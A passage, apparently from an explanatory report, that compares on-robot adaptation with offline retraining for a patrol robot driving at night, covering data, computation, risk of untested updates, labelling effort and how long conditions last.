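| Data | Mostly recent and unlabelled | Old and new recordings, with labels where people add them |
| Computation | Must fit the robot's processor and battery, unless the robot trains while parked | Can use much larger computers |
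| Main risk | An untested update controls the robot | The old policy stays in use until the new one is ready |

None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same robot at night. The closest evidence on retraining comes from Mallak and Maalouf, whose simulated car did better in the city after training with night recordings but worse at night on country roads with animals. Offline retraining can therefore also harm some skills, though engineers can discover this before installing the new version.

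Labelling is a large part of the work. If a person needs ten seconds to mark the holes in each of the patrol robot's 1,000 images from one lap, labelling the lap takes nearly three hours. But the robot could learn from those labels that a dark patch is more often a hole at night than by day, which it could not learn by predicting its own turns.

The better choice also depends on how long a condition lasts and whether it will return. A robot carrying an unexpected load or crossing a patch of ice needs to adapt within seconds, and the condition may be gone before engineers could retrain it. Night returns every day, so the patrol robot can spend its first few nights driving slowly under supervision while it collects recordings for retraining. In the meantime, it could adjust a few coefficients for slippery ground and leave the network that detects holes unchanged until engineers have tested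 a new one.
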